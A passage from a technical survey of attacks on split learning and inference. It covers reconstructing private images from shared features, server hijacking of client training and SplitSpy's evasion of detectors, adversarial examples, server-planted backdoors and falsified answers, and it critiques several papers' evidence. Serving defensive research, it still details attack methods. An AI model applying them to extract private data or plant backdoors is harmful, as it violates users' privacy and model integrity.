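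Many combinations of input and weights produce the same z. For instance, halving the brightness of the image and doubling the filter weights in the first layer leaves the features unchanged. Zhu and colleagues raise the same objection to UnSplit, and in their tests its pictures were unrecognisable at every level. At level 7, a round of training took nearly two hours with UnSplit, compared with about 0.17 seconds with SDAR.

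In Erdoğan and colleagues' own results, UnSplit reconstructs inputs well only when the client half is very shallow. On MNIST, the error for a trained client was 0.048 after one layer and between 0.095 and 0.124 after four or more, while a uniform grey image scores about 0.096. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.051 after one layer and at least 0.065 after that, which is no better than using the average colour. They also calculated that He and colleagues' black-box attack would need 12 queries on MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10 to match UnSplit after one layer, so a few dozen matched pairs were as useful as knowing the architecture.

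Erdoğan and colleagues report that UnSplit beats the query-free attack of He and colleagues, but they ran the query-free attack without a dataset. That attack learns its substitute client from labelled images, so the comparison is little evidence of how well it works under its own assumptions.

UnSplit can also infer labels in a U-shaped split. The server tries each possible label, calculates the gradient that label would produce, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one the client sent. This was always correct when the client kept only one final layer. With two final layers, Gao and Zhang measured an accuracy of 9.1% on MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-10, about chance level, while PCAT got 96.6% and 92.6%.

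### Depth and width

Keeping more layers on the device usually makes reconstruction harder, but how much harder varies widely between networks. Zecheng He and colleagues tested their query-free attack at ten split points in LeNet. Reconstruction quality generally fell with depth and dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer. That layer combines all its input values and reduces them from 400 to 120, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring values and so keeps the image's layout.

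He et al. therefore recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device. In the LeNet described earlier, the client would then hold 82% of the model's parameters, although the fully connected layer needs less arithmetic than either convolutional layer.

In ResNet-20, both the number of layers and the size of z seem to affect SDAR's error. The error rises from 0.0084 at level 4 to 0.0140 at level 6, even though z stays at 8,192 numbers. At level 7, z shrinks to 4,096 numbers and the error rises to 0.0212.

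Zhu and colleagues also varied the network's width (the number of filters in each layer) while cutting at level 7. Wider networks were easier to attack, even though f was more complex. Doubling the width doubles the size of z, while halving it leaves z with 2,048 numbers, fewer than the 3,072 in the image. They criticise earlier papers for testing attacks on wide and shallow client halves. For example, PCAT's CIFAR-10 network has up to 512 filters per layer, against at most 64 in ResNet-20, and its client half has at most four convolutional layers.

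Even a cut at level 9 didn't stop SDAR, whose error was still falling at the end of the experiment. At this level the client runs every convolutional layer, and the server has only 650 parameters. But the client still sends 4,096 numbers, because the pooling step that reduces them to 64 remains on the server. Moving this step to the client might protect the images better than several more convolutions would.

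Liu and colleagues offer a general explanation. They argue that depth helps only if it takes the features from describing the individual input to describing the model's decision. To locate this change, they measure how far the features of a class c spread around their average μ_c:

$$R_c^2 = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\|z_i-\mu_c\|^2$$

N_c is the number of inputs in the class. If R_c² is small, all cat pictures produce nearly the same features, and an attacker can tell that the picture shows a cat but not which one. R_c² also depends on the scale of the features, so layers can be compared fairly only on a common scale. In four image networks, cutting where the features become decision-like made the reconstruction error over four times as large as at shallow cuts.

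Cutting the model deeper gave little protection without this change. Liu and colleagues reconstructed images accurately even from the sixth and last layer of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The features at that layer still include a separate vector for each of 256 patches. In two residual networks, a deeper cut sometimes made reconstruction slightly easier.

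Their attackers had white-box or black-box access to the client. A cut that reliably stops them should also stop a server that cannot query the client, but a cut that stops such a server may not stop them.

### During training or afterwards

The strict case does not specify whether the server was present while f was changing, and most of the strong results are for servers that were present.

| Attack | What the server uses besides z | What the substitute has to match | State of the model in the reconstruction tests |
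|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | final g, labelled images | labels | finished |
| PCAT, Gao and Zhang | successive versions of g, labelled images | labels | in training |
| SDAR, Zhu and colleagues | successive versions of g, labelled images | labels and feature distribution | in training |
| FORA, *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* | unlabelled images | feature distribution | in training |
| UnSplit, Erdoğan and colleagues | architecture of f | the individual features z | untrained and finished |

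Only PCAT offers a direct comparison, because Gao and Zhang also trained substitutes against the final g. Following g through training raised accuracy from 91.7% to 96.9% on MNIST, from 85.6% to 89.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.8% to 73.5% on Tiny ImageNet. So a server that arrives after training still gets most of the classification accuracy, but these percentages don't measure how much worse its reconstructions would be.

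SDAR and FORA could probably also work on models that have finished training. Their losses compare the substitute's features with the real ones, which doesn't require the client half f to change. A fixed f should be an easier target, since the server could train on all the features it has logged. The server would no longer receive the private labels, but SDAR hardly needed them, and in a two-part split the server could use the model's own predictions instead. However, the published reconstruction scores for both attacks were measured during training.

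SDAR would probably guess labels less accurately after training. It guessed about 98% of private labels correctly, while a ResNet-20 usually classifies only about 90% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. But g had trained on the images whose labels SDAR guessed, and Zhu and colleagues argue that g retains information about them. A server that receives a new user's photograph wouldn't have this advantage.

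Reconstruction can also be harder when several clients take part in training. Zhu and colleagues divided the classes of Tiny ImageNet among ten clients who took turns training, and SDAR's error rose from 0.030 to 0.042. They suggest that updates from clients with such different data may keep the real model from converging properly, which leaves the server with a worse substitute.

### What matched pairs add

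*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how a server can reconstruct private images with a limited number of queries. The attack, FIA-Flow, runs ImageNet photographs through the real client half to collect up to 4,096 pairs of photographs and their features. It trains one network to translate the features into the compressed code that an image generator uses. A second network, built from the openly published generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, corrects this code in a single step to resemble that of a real photograph. The generator's decoder then turns the code into a picture.

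A ResNet-50 has four stages, each made of several blocks of convolutional layers. With the cut after the third block of a stage, FIA-Flow reached 30.0 dB in the first stage, 29.7 in the second, 26.3 in the third and 20.3 in the fourth, whose third block is its last. With only 128 pairs, it still reached 19.0 dB after the fourth stage, and a separate classifier recognised the correct object in 27.7% of its reconstructions, compared with 36.8% when FIA-Flow used the full set of pairs.

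Some of the detail in these pictures may be invented. Without the generator, the score after the fourth stage was 20.4 dB, slightly higher than with it, but the classifier recognised only 4.4% of the objects. The generator therefore makes the pictures much more recognisable without bringing their pixels closer to the original. When a language model described the originals and the reconstructions separately, the descriptions agreed on the main object in only 18% of cases.

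FIA-Flow thus belongs with the black-box attacks, because the strict server could not collect the training pairs it needs. Other recent attacks on finished image models also need more access than the strict case allows. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that the server knows every weight of f. They search the internal layers of an image generator for a picture whose features match z. For a server without the weights, they replace the gradient-based search with trial and error, which requires querying the client. The attackers in Liu and colleagues' work, and in recent work on text by Thomas, Dong, and Fan and Wang, also have the weights or can query the client. SDAR, published in 2025, needs no queries but attacks during training. A wider survey might find exceptions, but the newer results show more about how much z contains than about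 what a query-free server can recover from it.

A paper's stated threat model doesn't always make clear whether the attack depends on querying the client. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) describes its attacker as an honest-but-curious cloud that only observes, but the attacker trains on images paired with the features that the real client half computes from them. The attack targets vision transformers whose clients shuffle the patches or leave some out before sending them. One network predicts each patch's position, another fills in the missing patches, and a third produces the image. A server that cannot query the client would have to train all three on features from a substitute client, whose errors would affect every stage.

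## Attacks by a server that alters what it returns

A server that takes part in training does not have to imitate the client half, because it can change it. In each round the client updates its weights θ with whatever vector v the server returns:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} v$$

Here η is the learning rate. An honest server returns v = ∂L/∂z, the gradient of the agreed loss. The client can't verify this by itself, because computing ∂L/∂z requires g. If the server returns the gradient of a different loss, the client trains f to minimise that loss instead. The server still can't query the client, but it no longer has to guess what f does.

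### Feature-space hijacking

Pasquini and colleagues turned this power into an attack on privacy. The server drops the agreed task and trains three networks of its own. An encoder e turns public images X′ into features of the same size as z, and a decoder D turns them back into images. A discriminator d estimates the probability that a set of features came from e and not from the client. The server trains the three networks to minimise

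$$L_{e,D} = \text{MSE}\big(D(e(X')),\, X'\big), \qquad L_d = \log\big(1 - d(e(X'))\big) + \log d(Z)$$

and sends the client the gradient of

$$L_f = \log\big(1 - d(Z)\big)$$

This loss is low when d classifies the client's features as the encoder's, so the client trains f over successive rounds to produce features that resemble the output of e. The server can already invert such features, so it applies D to each z to obtain an approximation of the private image.

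The attack needs only unlabelled public images. A U-shaped split doesn't stop it, because the server ignores the gradient from the client's last layers and sends its own gradient to the client's first layers, f.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, handwritten characters from many alphabets (the Omniglot dataset) and CelebA faces. Good reconstructions took about 1,000 rounds for the digits and clothing, 2,000 for Omniglot and 3,000 for the faces. They also tried cutting the network at four depths. A deeper cut slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error, whereas SDAR and the other passive attacks usually got worse with depth. This is probably because a passive server has to imitate a complicated f, while here f has to imitate an encoder that the server deliberately made simple, and extra layers don't make that harder. In a two-part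 split the server can also prolong the attack, because clients rely on it to report how accurate the model is and when to stop.

In theory, hijacking has the same ambiguity that limits passive attacks, because L_f only trains the client to produce features with the right distribution. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that they use this loss as a substitute for the one they would prefer, which would compare f(x) with e(x) on the same image. The accurate reconstructions suggest that f rarely assigns these features to the wrong inputs in practice, probably for the same reason as with FORA.

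To learn one attribute, the server can replace the decoder with a classifier for it, trained on labelled public images. Pasquini and colleagues used a single linear layer to infer whether a face was a man's or a woman's. The attack was more than 90% accurate in every test and took fewer rounds than full reconstruction.

As a defence, the client can also add a loss that penalises the distance correlation between x and z. In tests on handwritten digits, this worked only when the penalty was so heavy that the model could no longer learn its task. The server overcame even the heaviest penalty by multiplying its own loss by 25.

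### Catching a hijack in progress

Clients can stop training if they notice the attack early enough, but Pasquini and colleagues expected early detection to be difficult. In a U-shaped split, the client computes the loss itself and would notice if it never fell. The server can hide the attack by training a separate network on the split features to do the agreed task, using the gradients from the client's last layers. It sends that network's output to the client, so the client's loss falls as expected, while f receives gradients only from d.

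The hijacking loss ignores the labels, which gives the client a way to detect the attack. In *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021), the client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. An honest server returns unusual gradients for such a batch, because learning the false labels conflicts with learning the true ones, but a hijacking server returns much the same gradients as before. The client compares the lengths and directions of the gradients from random-label and normal batches, and stops training if they are too similar.

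Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* how a server can evade this test. In their attack, SplitSpy, the server also trains an honest model for the agreed task, updating it 20 times for each round with the client. Images with false labels stand out because this model predicts their labels badly. The server returns honest gradients for the 10% to 40% of images whose labels the model predicts worst, and hijacking gradients for the rest. SplitGuard's scores for SplitSpy were as high as those for honest training, and the reconstructed photographs were about as good as those from an ordinary hijack. In a U-shaped split, the server would first have to infer the labels from the gradients, which Fu and colleagues argue is feasible.

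Their own detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, doesn't interfere with training. When a model learns to classify, two cat pictures tend to produce more similar gradients than a cat and a dog. Under a hijack this difference should mostly vanish. The client measures the gap in similarity between the two kinds of pair, how much their ranges overlap and how smoothly the similarities change over time. On four image datasets the detector caught the hijack at the 59th step, the earliest at which it could decide. At that point the server's reconstructions had an SSIM of at most 0.09, compared with 0.45 to 0.75 when nobody stopped the attack.

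Fu and colleagues also tried four attacks designed to fool their detector, and it caught all of them. In one, honest gradients made up 80% of the mixture that the server returned. It worked at first on two of the datasets, but honest gradients shrink as the classifier learns, so the hijacking gradients came to dominate the mixture. The detector was less reliable with batches of 16 images and with a very uneven mix of digits.

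Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results, because their proof that hijacking gradients have the same average for every class is flawed. It relies on the gradient formula containing no label, but the formula contains the features, which differ between cats and dogs, so the averages can differ too. The detector has good experimental support but no guarantee against a server that exploits this difference.

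*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) uses the client's computing power instead. Before training starts, the client briefly trains the whole network by itself on about 1% of its data and keeps the gradients that reach f. It then applies the local outlier factor, a standard outlier test that compares the density of points around a gradient with the density around its neighbours. The client raises the alarm if most of the recent gradients from the server are outliers. Erdoğan and colleagues report almost no false alarms and near-perfect detection of the known hijacking attacks, including SplitSpy.

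SplitOut has fewer settings to tune than the two earlier detectors, SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer, but the client must be able to train its own version of g. That is reasonable for a hospital that has a small image network and joins the scheme for access to other hospitals' data. A client that splits a language model because the model doesn't fit on its hardware can't do this. The earlier detectors need less computation, but they were designed for classification, where each input has one of a few labels.

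*Make Split, not Hijack* (2024) aims to prevent hijacking rather than detect it. Khan and Michalas's survey of attacks and defences, *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), credits one cryptographic method, function secret sharing, with stopping the attack. The method lets several parties compute a function together without showing one another their inputs, but Khan and Michalas consider it far from practical for split learning. Adding random noise to the gradients on the client's side did not stop hijacking in Fu and colleagues' tests.

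### When the weights stop changing

Hijacking depends entirely on the update rule given at the start of this section, and Khan and Michalas note that split inference involves no gradients and no model updates. In the strict case, where the client half is frozen, the server is therefore limited to passive reconstruction.

The server regains its influence if the client later fine-tunes f with the server's help. Freezing f also doesn't undo a hijack that has already happened. If the server hijacked f during training and trained a working g on the hijacked features, as in the trick for hiding the attack, the client would deploy a model that works but sends features the server can decode.

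### Adversarial examples from half a model

An active server can also make the finished model give wrong answers. In SLADV, Fan and colleagues' attack on a U-shaped split, the server prepares for this during training. To craft an adversarial example, an attacker normally needs the whole model or a labelled dataset to train a copy. This server has only g, so it trains a substitute client f̂ on unlabelled images to fill in the missing first layers.

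In each round, the server takes a public image x′, compares its substitute features with those of the client's current private image x, and computes

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \|\hat f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

It updates f̂ to reduce this difference and returns the vector

$$v = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{sim}}}{\partial z}$$

The first term is honest, so the client still learns its task. The second pulls f towards f̂, and α sets its strength.

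To attack a picture x, the server looks for a small change δ that moves the output of g as far as possible from its original direction. It minimises

$$\cos\big(g(\hat f(x)),\; g(\hat f(x+\delta))\big)$$

while keeping every entry of δ within a limit ε. The server needs neither labels nor the client's last layers for this. It relies on those layers giving a different answer when their input changes enough.

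Fan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images divided among ten clients. The clients kept the first two layers and the last one, leaving 15 to the server. The server's images came from CIFAR-10 itself, from two other sets of everyday photographs (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), or from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The paper reports how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on doctored test images, but gives no success rates for individual images. The table shows this loss for a server with 4,096 images, along with the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

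| α | Loss, SVHN | Loss, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary accuracy, SVHN | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest gradients) | 10.9 | 15.2 | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 27.8 | 35.2 | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 75.3% | 77.3% |

More than half of the effect at α = 1 comes from altering the gradients. At that setting, the losses on the other two datasets were 29.9 points (CIFAR-10) and 34.8 points (Tiny ImageNet). With only 128 images, the loss was still 14 to 20 points. Keeping the first four layers on the device instead of one, with the substitute unchanged, reduced the loss from 27.8 to 13.6 points for SVHN and from 35.2 to 27.5 for CIFAR-100.

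Why the altered gradients help is less clear than Fan and colleagues suggest. Their theory requires f̂ and f to give similar features to the same image, but L_sim compares features of two unrelated images. On average it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\,L_{\text{sim}} = \text{Var}\,\hat f(x') + \text{Var}\,f(x) + \big\|\mathbb{E}\,\hat f(x') - \mathbb{E}\,f(x)\big\|^2$$

where Var adds up the variances of all the features. Both halves can lower this by making their features vary less from one image to the next. Nothing in the formula rewards f̂ for treating a particular image as f does. The client's model may therefore have become easier to fool because its features were less distinct, which would also fit the loss of ordinary accuracy.

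The size of the effect is uncertain too. Fan and colleagues set ε to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is almost ten times the 8/255 that researchers commonly allow on CIFAR-10, and a person would see the change. They also describe taking a single step from δ = 0. There the two outputs of g are identical, so the cosine is at its maximum, its gradient is zero and the step would change nothing. The experiments presumably started from random noise. Fan and colleagues don't report a test with purely random noise of the same strength, which would show how much the substitute client contributes. They report that SLADV beat two established attacks, which lowered the model's accuracy by 19 to 25 points. Those attacks used the settings from their original papers, so they may not have added the same amount of noise as SLADV.

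The attacker must still get a doctored picture into the deployed model, such as the medical diagnosis system that Fan and colleagues consider. The attacker doesn't need to see the features or even the answer, so hiding z from everyone gives no protection. But the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. This limitation matters little if the only possible diagnoses are "ill" and "healthy", but much more if there are hundreds.

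### Two opposite results on backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose in advance whenever a trigger, such as a small white square, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant backdoors by adding images that contain the trigger, with false labels, to the training data. A split-learning server cannot do this because the data stay with the client.

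In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) tried two ways around this in a two-part split. They generously assumed that the server had the labels, the architecture of f, and as much data as each client, drawn from the same distribution. The trigger was a large square of 8 × 8 pixels.

In the first method, the server ran a surrogate client on its own images, half of which contained the trigger, and trained g on a weighted average of the honest and the poisoned loss. This achieved success rates of up to 100% on MNIST digits. It failed in most settings on clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures, where the best results were just under 79%, mainly with a single client that kept only the first layer. In the second method, an autoencoder converted clean features into imitations of triggered ones before they reached g. Its success rate was close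 to zero in almost every setting.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic Poisoning*, succeeded with an attack in three stages:

1. While the clients train normally, the server trains a substitute client on a small labelled dataset that includes triggered images. An additional classifier rewards the substitute for giving these images clearly different features.
2. The server trains the substitute and g together on its own data until both the task and the backdoor work well.
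3. The server freezes the substitute and steers the real client towards it with a discriminator, as in feature-space hijacking. It also keeps returning gradients for the agreed task, so the model doesn't suddenly stop working.

The results below are for a ResNet-18 shared with ten clients, which kept the layers up to the end of the first block.

| Dataset | Backdoor success | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after the attack |
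|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.8% | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.4% | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 93.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.2% | 56.1% | 51.4% |

Both threat models allow the server to influence the client through the returned gradients. The difference lies in what each server did with that permission. For the surrogate method, the combined loss is

$$L_{\text{comb}} = w\,L(z) + (1-w)\,L(\hat z)$$

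where ẑ are the features from the surrogate and w is a weight. The second term doesn't depend on z, so the gradient for the real client is w ∂L/∂z, the honest gradient multiplied by a constant. The backdoor reaches f only indirectly, through changes in g. Yu and colleagues' discriminator takes z itself as input, and its gradient tells the client directly how to make its features resemble those of the backdoored substitute.

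Tajalli and colleagues offer a more pessimistic explanation. The update to a layer's weights is the product of the returned gradient and the layer's input. The server controls the gradient, but the input comes from a clean image, so the server can't reproduce the update that a triggered image would have caused. This is correct, but it rules out only one way of planting a backdoor. A different series of updates might also lead to a client half that preserves the trigger.

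The effect of the client's depth supports the steering explanation. In Tajalli and colleagues' experiments, putting more layers on the client's side generally made the backdoor fail. They think the backdoor worked on MNIST because a few convolutions leave the trigger visible in the features even if f never learned to preserve it. With steering, moving one more block to the client raised the attack's success rate on all four datasets, including from 86.8% to 91.8% on CIFAR-10. Extra layers can blur a trigger the client hasn't learned, but they also give a steered client more capacity to learn it. The two studies used different networks and triggers, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

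Yu and colleagues also call their attack imperceptible, which seems optimistic. A client that knows how easy MNIST is would wonder why accuracy was only 94.3%. The attack includes the same steering step that detectors look for, and SplitOut flagged an earlier backdoor attack that relied on it. The server's images came from the original training set, so the results don't show how well the attack would work with public data.

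*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids detection by not altering the gradients. In a U-shaped split, the server follows the protocol until training ends and records the split features. It then trains a substitute client on public images and uses it to find the features that a trigger affects most. Because it can't see the labels, it sorts the recorded data into clusters and picks the centre of one as the target. It then retrains g to send triggered features to that target while treating the recorded features as before. Pu and colleagues report a considerable success rate with little effect on normal accuracy. A server can therefore plant a backdoor without steering the client, provided it can find a trigger that survives in the features of an unmodified f.

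### Wrong answers at inference

A server that hosts a finished model can cause errors much more simply, by returning something other than g(z). It needs no public data, substitute client or knowledge of f to do this.

In a two-part split, the server sees each answer and can choose which ones to change. If g(z) is "tumour", it can return "no tumour". In a U-shaped split, it doesn't know what the client's last layers will compute from its output, but it can store another patient's features z₂ and return g(z₂), which gives the client a plausible diagnosis for the wrong person. To falsify the answer for a particular person, the server also has to recognise that person's request from its timing, the account it came from or the features themselves. If an accomplice submits the input, a trigger of the kind Pu and colleagues use could identify the request.

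The client can check for this in a few ways, none of them complete. If it or the developer has a trusted copy of g, it can recompute a random sample of answers. Suppose the server falsifies a share p of its answers and the client recomputes k of them. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the server falsifies 1% of its answers and the client checks 300 at random, the client has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer. But a server that falsifies one answer in 100,000 would almost certainly escape the same check, and falsifying that one answer may be all the attacker wants.

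A client that can't run g can test the server by storing some inputs with the answers it received while it trusted the server, then mixing those inputs in with its real requests. It should reuse each input only once, because the server could recognise a repeat. Even then, the server has already seen the features, when the client obtained the reference answer. The client can avoid this problem by using new inputs whose answers a human expert already knows, but an honest model also makes mistakes, so the client can only look for an unusual error rate.

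A client could detect most tampering by sending the same features to two independent hosts and comparing the results, if the hosts don't collude. This doubles the server computation and gives a second operator the chance to reconstruct the input. The comparison must also tolerate small rounding differences between machines.

All of these checks compare the server's answer with some reference, and a backdoor in g can defeat them. If the server planted the backdoor before handing out the trusted copy, recomputing an answer with that copy gives the same backdoored result. Test inputs reveal the backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger.

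## How close the public data must be

Apart from UnSplit, every query-free attack on images described so far needs public data that resemble the private inputs. Papers often describe the resemblance with a phrase like "the same domain", which can mean several things:

- The public and private inputs are different samples from the same distribution, such as two halves of one dataset.
- They show the same kind of thing but come from different sources, such as two collections of faces.
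- They are the same kind of data, but the public set lacks some classes. It might have only animals when the private set also has vehicles.
- They are unrelated, such as photographs of house numbers and chest X-rays.

The list is only roughly in order of distance. A public set that lacks one class in a hundred may be closer to the private data than a complete set from another camera. Size is separate from distance, since a server may have a few well-matched images or a million poorly matched ones.

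A company that hosts a hospital's model could download X-rays from elsewhere, but it would struggle to get other X-rays from the same hospital. A realistic attacker would therefore use data from a different source, whereas many of the strongest published results use samples from the same distribution as the client's data.

### Leakage and good guesses

The server uses public data to train its substitute client or, in feature-space hijacking, the encoder that the real client has to imitate. It also learns from this data what private inputs generally look like (a prior). A decoder trained only on faces tends to output a face whatever features it receives, so a convincing face doesn't prove that the server learned anything about the person in the private photograph.

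SDAR uses a separate discriminator for each of these jobs. The one that compares features accounted for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. After removing it, Zhu and colleagues also removed the one that makes the pictures look realistic, and the error at level 7 rose only from 0.0579 to 0.0607. The decoder also learns a prior by rebuilding the public images, though, so these figures don't completely isolate the prior's effect.

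To find out how much the features contributed, an experimenter can compare the reconstruction with the best guess the server could make without z. For squared error, the best single guess is the average input, and its error is the variance of the inputs. The law of total variance gives the most that any attack can gain over this guess:

$$\text{Var}(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(x \mid z)\big] = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]\big)$$

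A simple score for an attack is the share of the guessing error that it removes:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{attack}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{guess}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an attack no better than guessing scores 0. On CIFAR-10, guessing the average colour gives an error of about 0.063, so SDAR scores 0.66 at level 7 and PCAT scores 0.10. Strictly, the guess should use everything the server has except z. The server doesn't know the average of the private images, so the guess should be the average of the public images, or of the public cat images if the server knows that the label is "cat".

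Realistic images can score worse than blurred ones. If the server ignores z and picks a random image from the right distribution, its expected error is 2Var(x), twice that of the average image, and S is −1. This is true even though a random face looks much more convincing than the average of thousands of faces.

In the results of *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* for its deepest cut on CIFAR-10, two measures again disagree. FORA had a lower SSIM than PCAT but did better on LPIPS, which compares images through the internal features of a trained network (0.628 against 0.676, where lower is closer). FORA's pictures may therefore have looked more like photographs in general without looking more like the client's originals. The paper also shows faces that look better after the server adds a pretrained image generator, StyleGAN, but it gives no scores for them. Some of the added detail may be invented, as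 with FIA-Flow.

### Hijacking with the wrong faces

Reconstructing private inputs of a kind that the public data lack is better evidence of leakage, because the server can't have learned their appearance from the public set. In an example from Pasquini and colleagues, the public data were CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, most of them white and within a fairly narrow age range. The private data were UTKFace, which covers ages from 0 to 116 and several ethnic groups. Feature-space hijacking reconstructed UTKFace's infants and black-and-white pictures, although CelebA has neither.

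Attacking CelebA with UTKFace as the public data gave almost the same average error as using public images from CelebA itself. However, the researchers had cropped and centred both collections with the same tool, which removed one difference that a real server might face. A server that doesn't know how the client crops its photographs would have to guess.

Pasquini and colleagues also ran ten attacks on handwritten digits, removing a different digit from the public set each time. The error on the missing digit was usually only slightly higher than on the others. It was larger for zero, which they attribute to the digit's unusual shape, though they still consider its reconstructions accurate. The discriminator may also have contributed, because it penalises features that no public digit would produce and so trains the client's model to make a zero resemble some other digit.

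A harder test used STL-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, to attack Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. About 95% of the private classes were new to the server. The reconstructions had altered colours and lacked some details, but the objects remained recognisable. In another test, 900 pictures of skin lesions were enough to reconstruct images from a separate, more varied collection of about 10,000. The evidence for both tests consists of sample pictures, so the loss of quality is hard to compare with that of other attacks.

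Hijacking probably tolerates poor public data because the server doesn't have to discover how the client works. It needs an encoder and a decoder that can handle many kinds of image. The simple convolutional networks it uses mostly process small regions of an image, where edges and colours look much alike whether the image shows a dog or a lorry.

### SDAR with less data

SDAR must learn how an unmodified client behaves, but it needs surprisingly few public images to do so. The table shows its error on CIFAR-10 at level 7 as the public set shrinks relative to the private one.

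| Size of public set | ResNet-20 | PlainNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the private set | 0.0212 | 0.0350 |
| 50% | 0.0225 | 0.0353 |
| 20% | 0.0232 | 0.0365 |
| 10% | 0.0248 | 0.0363 |
| 5% | 0.0297 | 0.0435 |

Reducing the public set to 5% lowers S from 0.66 to 0.53 for ResNet-20 and from 0.44 to 0.31 for PlainNet-20. In both cases the server still does clearly better than guessing.

Missing classes had a less regular effect. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the error for ResNet-20 was 0.0220 with all the classes, 0.0241 with one missing, 0.0231 with five missing and 0.0329 with ten missing. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a limited decline, but the average covers all the private images, and 90% of them belonged to classes the server had seen. If the error on those 90 classes had stayed at 0.0220, the error e on the other ten would have to satisfy

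$$0.9 \times 0.0220 + 0.1\,e = 0.0329$$

which gives e ≈ 0.13. Filling every image with CIFAR-100's average colour would score only about 0.07. So either the server reconstructed the unseen classes much worse than a blank image, or losing them also damaged its reconstructions of familiar classes. The first is possible because SDAR's decoder receives the label as an input and never had a correct picture for those ten labels. The results also became less consistent, with the spread across five runs rising from 0.0014 to 0.0070.

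SDAR cannot use public classes that the real model doesn't have. Suppose g distinguishes the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the server has a picture of a tulip. None of the ten labels is correct, so the server can't use the picture to train its substitute through g. Zhu and colleagues point out that PCAT has the same limitation. Their experiments always took the public images from the same dataset as the private ones, so the results don't show how SDAR performs with images from another source.

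### FORA with other objects and other faces

FORA does not use labels and can use any images of the right size. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tests it with several public datasets at the second cut.

| Private data | Public data | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 22.8 dB | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 22.2 dB | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, vehicles only | 20.4 dB | 0.77 |
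| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, animals only | 18.4 dB | 0.73 |
| CelebA | CelebA test images | 21.6 dB | 0.78 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 17.1 dB | 0.48 |

For images of objects, changing the source of the public data made almost no difference, but the change was mild. CINIC-10 without its CIFAR-10 images consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes.

Removing either the animals or the vehicles did more damage. A public set of only vehicles worked better than one of only animals, even though vehicles cover only four of the ten classes and animals make up 60% of the private images. The paper suggests that vehicles vary more in appearance, which helps the substitute client generalise. It doesn't report separate scores for the missing classes, so a server with only vehicles may have reconstructed private images of vehicles well and those of animals less well.

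For faces, changing the source of the public data nearly tripled the mean squared error. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* attributes this to face images being more sensitive to differences in how people select and align them. That would fit the contrast with hijacking, where Pasquini and colleagues aligned both collections in the same way, whereas *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* mentions only resizing.

Alignment could lead FORA to a wrong result, just as the difference in variance misled the server in the example with two numbers. If the private faces fill more of the frame than the public ones, a substitute client that enlarges its input would match the real features better than an accurate copy of f. The decoder would learn to undo the enlargement, so it would draw the private faces too small.

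The number of public images mattered less than their source. With half as many, FORA's reconstructions looked almost the same. With a fifth as many (1,000 images of objects or 2,000 of faces), they lost a little quality but kept their outlines and most of their detail. The server must still know what kind of data the client is sending. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* lists attacking without that knowledge as an unsolved problem.

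### AloePri and its secret vocabulary

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence and provides the clearest graded test for language. The defence, AloePri, was developed mainly at ByteDance and lets a cloud server run a language model without access to readable text. The client chooses a secret permutation τ of the vocabulary and uses it to replace every token. If τ maps "fever" to "bridge" and "cough" to "seven", the server receives "bridge seven" instead of "fever cough". The server's answer is encoded with the same permutation, which the client reverses. AloePri can therefore be treated as a U-shaped split in which the client half is only a lookup table.

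An ordinary model would make no sense of such a prompt, so the client transforms the model before giving it to the server. Let W_e be the embedding table, with one row per token, and W_h the output layer, with one column per token. The server receives

$$\tilde W_e = \Pi\,(W_e + N_e)\,P, \qquad \tilde W_h = Q\,(W_h + N_h)\,\Pi^{\top}, \qquad PQ = I$$

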